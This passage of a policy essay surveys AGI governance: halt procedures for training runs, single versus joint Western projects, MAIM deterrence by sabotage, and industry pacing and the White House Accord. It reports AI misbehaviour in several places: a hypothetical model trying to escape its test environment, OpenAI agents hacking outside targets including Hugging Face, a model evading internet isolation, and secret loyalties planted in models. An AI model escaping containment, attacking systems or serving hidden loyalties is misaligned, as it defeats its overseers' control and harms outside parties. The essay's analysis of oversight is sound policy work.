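Suppose an engineer notices that a model in training is trying to break out of its test environment. The engineer could halt the run immediately by contacting one senior colleague on duty, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within a few more hours, and the board would decide whether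 to resume the run. The president could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through the same colleague because the data centre would have no outside connection for a remote switch. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power, letting anyone who suspects a fault pull a cable that stops the production line.

The leadership would receive reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing power used for a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff could take safety objections to a three-person panel, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can, and could stay anonymous by sending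 a representative.

The technical teams would have to convince a supermajority of the board that going ahead was safe before they began training a model, refined it, used it inside the project (including for recursive self-improvement), or gave it access to more systems, data or computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a full safety case for models far more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

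The project would also have its own auditors, a team estimating the probability of catastrophe, and limits on how much research AI could do by itself. A geopolitics division would track rivals and prepare for an attack, theft of model weights, or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to check compliance with international agreements, in case the project had to give up on building AGI quickly.

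The board would need an act of Congress to make its decisions binding. Even then, the government would probably have set up the project to beat China, so a board that stopped work for a year would be defying a president who had staked national security on winning. Letting any engineer halt a run would also let a spy among the engineers do it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this risk is tolerable because only senior staff could extend a halt beyond the first hour or so.

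### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps only slightly. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

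A government-run project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Combining all the West's computing power might lengthen the American lead, but China might centralise in response, and might do it faster. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy might slow such a large project too. If its leaders had justified it as the way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause at the critical moment, even with a large lead.

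Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier. Forethought expects centralisation to protect the weights better from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could also give several companies the same protection, or require them to pay for it. The June order suggests that officials could impose strict security rules on private laboratories.

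Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. When several projects compete, experts at each have the skill and incentive to expose misconduct at the others, and companies have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its strongest AI for itself, and it would work closely with the White House because it would have the president's full attention. Someone could also more easily give its models secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve one person or group, because few people outside the project would be able to find them. A law could require the project to sell access and submit to oversight, but it would be a less reliable check than competition because the government could repeal it.

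Forethought's best guess is that one Western project would be worse than several, mainly for this reason, though it says nobody should be very confident either way. The conclusion depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. Forethought puts the chance below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent might accept much more concentration of power for even a modest improvement in safety. But Forethought doubts that a single project would improve safety, because of China's likely response.

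Forethought disputes the argument that the West will end up with one project anyway and so should start designing a good one now. Training costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns revenue *R* and each project costs *C*, the market can support roughly *R*/*C* projects that share the revenue equally, so two can survive as long as *R* is more than twice *C*. The government could also stop the leader from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. It can be deeply involved without merging the projects, as it is with defence contractors.

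Forethought also suggests a compromise. One project would do only safety testing and the initial training, which is the most expensive stage. Private companies would then adapt its models and sell them to the public. The West could control the pace of development through that one project and still have many companies competing to use the results. This would still depend on the central project staying within its limits once it had the strongest models in the world.

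### Sharing the project between states

Several governments could also run a project together. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, named after the American delegate Bernard Baruch, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mining. It would have licensed and inspected safer activities, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working.

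The Soviet Union had no bomb and expected the other members to outvote it. It wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first, and it would not give up its veto. The plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. An American offer on AGI would face the same problem of who gives up what first, because the trailing country would have to stop trying to catch up while the leader still had its advantage.

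Later proposals for AGI have borrowed from institutions that governments did manage to create. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory founded in 1954, hosts scientists from many countries and shares its costs among its members. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was a consortium of countries that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. They left open how governments would agree to ban such development elsewhere or enforce the ban.

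The most detailed design is "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make essential parts of the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought admits that this would bring AGI sooner, but accepts it because a project far ahead of everybody else could stop at dangerous points without losing its lead.

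Bostrom has proposed a private alternative called open global investment. One or more companies would build AGI under stronger government regulation, and anyone in the world could buy their shares. People and governments abroad would then have a financial stake in AGI without having to negotiate a joint laboratory.

| Model | Who owns it | Who votes | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | Member states, with no veto over punishment | All countries, for peaceful uses under licence |
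| CERN | Member states, which pay roughly in proportion to national income | One vote per state | Everyone, through published results |
| Intelsat in 1964 | Investors designated by member countries | By investment, with 61 percent for the United States at first | Paying users around the world |
| MAGIC | Member states together | Member states | Members share the benefits, and nobody else builds advanced AI |
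| Intelsat for AGI | 52 percent the United States, 15 percent the other founders, 10 percent countries that obey the limits, 23 percent later investors | Countries, by equity, with two-thirds needed for major decisions | Members, plus cheap but restricted access for countries that obey the limits |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | Shareholders, within the law of the company's home country | Customers |

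In Intelsat for AGI, the United States could settle most questions alone with its 52 percent stake. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need about 15 more percentage points, almost exactly what the other eight founders hold together.

Companies, however, could buy equity but not vote with it. If they bought the whole 23 percent set aside for later investors, countries would hold only 77 percent. If the project counted only the countries' shares, the United States would have 52/77 of the vote, or 67.5 percent, which is enough to pass major decisions alone. Forethought's proposal also requires six of the nine founders to agree, but its draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote. The omission looks like an oversight, and it would remove the main check on American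 power.

The allies would also have some physical control. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to cooperate to unlock a model. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project after the project has built AGI. The encryption would protect stored models better than running ones, because chips need usable weights to run a model.

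### How quickly, how securely and with whom

Shared institutions usually take years to build. CERN's members took more than four years to go from a UNESCO resolution in 1950 to a ratified convention. If Brundage's 2025 forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 is roughly right, a similar process starting now would finish too late. Intelsat moved faster by starting small. A first group of countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, and the consortium had a satellite in orbit by the following April, though a permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973. Forethought's proposal copies this approach. A small group of founders would sign a temporary treaty, which members would replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

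A national government can act much sooner, at least on a small scale. The Commerce Department took two models off the market with only a letter. Forcing companies into one project would take much longer if they resisted. The courts have still not settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which concerns only one supplier's place in defence contracts. Bostrom's model would be the quickest, since the companies already exist and several are preparing to sell shares to the public.

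A shared project could concentrate its work in one organisation or spread it across countries, and either choice creates security risks. A "CERN for AGI" could copy CERN's shared funding and voting but not its practice of publishing results, which would defeat the purpose of controlling AGI. MAGIC would put everything in one highly secure organisation, giving attackers a single target. Intelsat for AGI would spread data centres across several countries to help hold the United States to its commitments, but each country would add staff, buildings and networks to protect. If any founder could use the shutdown switches alone, an enemy who broke into one government's systems might be able to stop the entire project. Open global investment does little in itself to improve security. The companies would still need the same protection from spies, and shareholders might object to paying for it.

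The hardest part of any shared project is getting countries to join, especially the United States, which has the most to lose by sharing. Forethought argues that the United States would gain allied money, talent and a more secure supply of chips, while keeping control of most decisions. Its allies could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make the most advanced chips, and other countries could ban their citizens from working on American projects or try to build their own AGI together. A few might even threaten cyberattacks or war. Forethought accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe another country is about to build superintelligence.

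The plan's chances depend heavily on that belief. If American leaders think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. If they think it could set off an explosion of new technology within a year, they would pay much more to secure their position, and their allies would take greater risks to avoid being left out. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but considers the first case more likely.

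Countries outside the project would have to accept a limit on their own training runs, initially 10^27 arithmetic operations. Those that complied would receive some equity, access to approved models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with any that refused. Forethought would encourage China to join as a later member, and it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Even if China bought the whole 23 percent open to later investors, it would fall well short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. It would be a permanent minority among American allies, much as the Soviet Union would have been in 1946.

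China might therefore stay out and keep building, and the project would have to stay ahead of China or restrain it some other way. A UN-run project would give China a larger role and look more legitimate to the rest of the world. Forethought considers it less feasible, partly because the great powers could deadlock it with their Security Council vetoes.

Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the feasible alternatives, even though its earlier analysis leaned against a single Western project. Unlike a single Western project, a coalition would divide control among countries that each have reason to fear the others. Forethought is still unsure whether this would be enough. It is least sure that a coalition would be better than well-regulated private companies, which would spread power more widely from the start.

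Under open global investment, a Chinese pension fund or a Kenyan teacher could own part of the company that built AGI simply by buying shares, provided that their own government and the company's allowed it. But the shares would give them little say over how fast the company went or what it did with the system, and their money would be safe only as long as the company's home government respected their rights. In June, the United States cut off every foreign user of two models in one afternoon, including those in allied countries. Foreign investors would want firm legal protection against similar treatment, and a treaty would be the strongest form.

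## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that feared a rival's AGI project might try to sabotage it. Katzke and Futerman treat that danger as a reason not to race, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using it as a deterrent. They argue that no great power will bid for dominance through AI if each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies.

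### How the threat would work

Rivals would have little reason to trust a state whose superintelligence gave it a decisive strategic advantage. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, an American promise to use the system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Other states therefore have a motive to stop the project, and for now they also have the means. Frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

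A government would probably begin by spying on the rival project, and might then secretly interfere with a training run to make the model worse. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step on this escalation ladder would warn the rival and give it a chance to back down.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this to happen by default, and they propose ways to make it less dangerous. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance and keep discussing which projects would provoke them. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals would learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot, at first by spying and later through inspections. Neither side would protect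 its projects so heavily that it seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance.

The strategy's other two parts are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, guard model weights, and require safeguards that stop models from helping people make pathogens or attack infrastructure. Competitiveness means staying strong without seeking dominance, for example by making more AI chips at home so that a war over Taiwan could not cut off the supply.

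Nonproliferation and deterrence have conflicting security requirements, because companies have to keep terrorists out while leaving rival governments a way in. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to reach the top of the five-level security scale. Companies would have to stay below that level on purpose and accept that a state able to sabotage a model could probably steal it too.

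### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| A visible trigger | Satellites and radar detect a missile launch within minutes | Governments must infer progress from chips, buildings, power use and stolen information |
| A known red line | A nuclear attack on a country or its allies | Fully automated AI research is the main example, but automation increases by degrees |
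| A credible threat | Each superpower has enough warheads to destroy the other | Cyberattacks may only cause delay, and missile strikes on a nuclear power could start a war |
| Survivable retaliation | Submarines and other protected forces can strike back after an attack | The attack comes first, and works only if the target stays vulnerable |

MAIM and MAD differ most on retaliation. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

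*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the probability that a first strike disarms the enemy, *V* the value of success, *D* the loss from failure, and *I* the loss from the attack itself. Striking is worthwhile only if π*V* is greater than *I* + (1 − π)*D*. When submarines push π towards zero, no prize is large enough to justify a strike. In the paper's model of the AGI race, a state that waits does not reduce the chance of catastrophe, because its rival may cause one anyway. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect whether a state races. MAIM is an attempt to restore a penalty that falls on the state that races.

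Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the comparison with MAD. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which rely on prevention and need no second strike. Sabotage can also deter when nobody can prove who did it, since a developer loses the training run either way. They add that MAIM would only have to hold for some years, until states could replace it with something easier to verify, whereas MAD has had to work for generations.

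### Seeing a rival's progress

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge how close a rival was to superintelligence, because counting chips and data centres would not reveal better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised them when it was released in January 2025. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new design and fail to act in time.

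The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, many with several sites. Each government might also spread false information about its progress. Espionage adds tension because a spy who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems come with any race to superintelligence. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would still spy on and misjudge one another, and would communicate less. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that governments would observe one another well enough for MAIM to work.

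David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raises a related problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it can't see it without the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja's solution is espionage, which intelligence agencies do anyway and which lax security makes easy. Espionage gets harder as security improves, and Aschenbrenner and many others want security to improve quickly.

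### Drawing the line

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this is dangerously late. By then a developer might be only a short step from superintelligence, and a rival would have to notice, decide and act before the developer took it. A developer could also approach the line in small increments, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. At Anthropic, for example, people still choose most of the problems that Claude works on. If they chose half next year and a tenth the year after, it would be unclear which year China should act.

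The time rivals would have to respond depends on how fast automated research moves. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would be enough time. If it proved faster, they would set the red line earlier. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have hinted that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's example is Russian drones near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get one shot down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

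In both examples, the uncertainty is about the response. Everyone would know if the grid went down. With automated research, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened, and an attacker would have to persuade its rival, its allies and its own public that it was acting in self-defence.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to observe and prevent than a change in how a laboratory organises its research. But this would hold back much ordinary use of AI, and MAIM would then prevent advanced development rather than manage it.

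### What sabotage can achieve

Commercial data centres are large and fairly fragile and have no air defences of their own (The Conversation, 2026), and Iran showed in March 2026 how exposed this leaves them. Before dawn on 1 March, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also hit, though perhaps not on purpose. The attacks forced the facilities offline and disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), this was the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime.

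The attacks were less successful as deterrence. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes them as part of Iran's wider effort to restore its power to deter. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, says Iran tried and failed to make the Emirates hesitate over their AI plans. China would take a far greater risk if it carried out similar attacks in Virginia, because the United States, unlike the Emirates, has nuclear weapons.

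In a critical commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr doubted that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis doubts that lesser attacks would stop a determined state. Developers watch training closely, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going at a slower pace.

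*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes as precedents. These examples only partly support the case for deterrence, since Germany and Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation and North Korea built a bomb anyway.

The RAND researchers also saw little reason for a state to give in, since it would lose about as much by halting its project as by having a rival sabotage it. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would be worth 100 times what it costs to build. If a state lost only what it had spent when its project failed, it would try unless its rivals had a better than 99 percent chance of stopping it. If failure also brought a punishment as large as the prize, a chance of about 50 percent would be enough to deter it. This is why Abecassis thinks MAIM would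 come to rely on threats against targets beyond AI, which are much more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods than fully automated research, if such research attracted the worst attacks. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, other states would have a clearer idea of its intentions. All of this would slow the rival down, which is a more modest goal than deterring it but might still buy valuable time.

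### The pressure to strike early

A state with worrying but incomplete intelligence can wait for more or attack now. Waiting could mean permanent subjection, so attacking may look less risky. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack if it suspects a breakthrough, so each has a reason to go first. The RAND researchers warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They added that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to prevent the attack, so the threat also gives it a reason to hurry.

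Protecting AI projects against sabotage could make things worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. Rivals would lose the milder options, which let them back down with little loss.

There are also reasons to think states would hesitate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible explosion in AI capabilities might alarm a government just as much.

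In a September 2026 report, *Superpowers and AGI*, the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes urged the United States to begin preparing for China's approach to AGI, including by making plans to bomb Chinese data centres (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Stokes calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (Developpez.com, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*).

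Hendrycks and Khoja think the ladder lowers the risk of panic because it gives governments something to do short of war. Mazarr would rather have governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and society-wide defences. He would also hide, disperse and harden data centres, which is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires.

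Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven advances, so there will be no single moment when one country can gain total dominance. He also finds little sign that Chinese experts expect such a moment. If he is right, neither side has much reason to attack. But when AI is improving quickly, even steady progress can leave one side far behind, and a side that concluded it was about to lose for good would find it hard to keep a promise not to attack.

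### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it. They also recommend that governments try to make this standoff stable, because they consider it safer than the alternatives. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is bad, and critics sometimes answer the wrong one.

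Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads and China does the sabotaging. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China expects this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will use sabotage to delay the American effort by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25 percent chance that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States backs down, and about a 17 percent chance that China does so and the United States refuses. These are one researcher's guesses, but they make the dangerous outcome about two-thirds as likely as the one MAIM's supporters want.

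Whether to encourage the standoff depends on what one fears most. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long delay might accept a real risk of war to get that delay. But someone who thinks nuclear war is the greater danger, or who would hate to share the future with the Chinese government, would want China to expect severe retaliation if it attempted sabotage.

Russia complicates both claims. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* observes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first, so Russia may have more to gain from sabotage than China does. Russia also has no leading AI project to hold back in exchange for American restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country in this position might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack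 in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also considers whether a state might fight to secure the advantages of AGI for itself as well as to deny them to others.

### After the standoff

MAIM could keep any one country from building superintelligence first, but it leaves open who eventually builds it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states would in time automate AI research slowly and under joint supervision, taking few risks and agreeing in advance on how to share the benefits. The United States and China would have to agree on who supervised the work, how much risk was acceptable and what each would receive. A shared international project would raise much the same questions, but under MAIM each side would negotiate while able to damage the other's data centres.

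Hendrycks and Khoja think that the ability to detect and stop cheating would make an agreement possible, because neither side would accept limits without it. Delaney agrees that a standoff would give both countries a reason to develop better verification. Until they had it, each would be tempted to try a secret breakout before the other did.

An American president who wanted to avoid provoking China would also have to control several private companies, any of which might cross the line first. Their executives could wait for the government to impose a limit or agree on one among themselves.

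## The case for companies slowing down together

AI companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, or adopt matching limits, before any law or treaty requires it. Supporters of pacing want several companies to do this at once, since one that slowed down alone would soon fall behind.

### From a conditional offer to a plan

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause for a time if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to join and agree on what would start and end a pause and who would rule on disputes. Anthropic expected cheating to be hard to catch, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly carried on could take the lead.

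In July, about 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government gets involved.

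In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026).

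A few days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the industry to slow down. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time on alignment.

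Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed within hours of Amodei's call to slow down, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Trent was unimpressed, and wrote that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the companies already there. Agreeing in public also committed the three men to very little, since Amodei had not yet said how much anyone should slow down.

### Three steps, from one company to the world

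Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei gave METR, a research group that tests frontier models, as an example of a suitable evaluator.

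An assessor who sees only a finished model cannot tell whether the company used it for research the week before, but one working inside the company might. Amodei therefore treats on-site assessors as the way to verify any later promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for anyone else, and Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

The next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support. In the last step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not think the steps had to happen strictly in this order.

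According to ABC News, Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Getting the United States and its adversaries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

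Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from Cold War arms control, because he thought a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive. Amodei's comparison works only if a small lead matters less than Aschenbrenner thought. Amodei has become more open to international cooperation since January.

### The White House Accord

Trump had resisted calls for a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. No Chinese company signed.

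Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
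3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that laws might eventually make sense, but the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

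*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) noted that some signatories already had several of these controls. But the controls had not always worked. OpenAI had disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A board committee could help with that kind of failure if the warnings reached it and its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

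The four layers concern how carefully a company works, and none limits how fast it goes. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei later said the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor could satisfy the third layer with periodic visits, which would reveal much less than being based at the company.

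### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The research group AI Impacts asked what prevents Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing on a pause, since all four say AI poses a huge risk and each has enormous influence. One answer is that the agreement might be illegal.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to restrict what they sell. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Agreeing to slow research can also break the law. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. The carmakers were accused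 of holding back a technology that protected the public, while AI companies would be holding back one they consider dangerous, but a court might not accept the distinction.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with each other, because rivals who reach the same decision separately have not conspired. Even a weak case gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown.

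Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before working on safety. Both may be right, because a company can improve its security or invite evaluators on its own, but it cannot agree with a competitor on how fast each will go without antitrust risk. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A badly drafted exemption could let the largest companies discuss prices or shut out smaller ones in the name of safety. Companies could also coordinate through a supervised voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.

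A law that set the same limits for every company would remove the problem, because the companies would be obeying a statute instead of an agreement. Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates thought it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

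The leak damaged Anthropic's claim to be pressing for strict rules. A danger that experts consider serious but distant might never count as imminent, or might count only after the company had used the model to build a better one. Six weeks later, Amodei took a firmer public position on state regulation, writing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for harm it caused. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

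### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier in general. He said Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators and had two new measures of its own.

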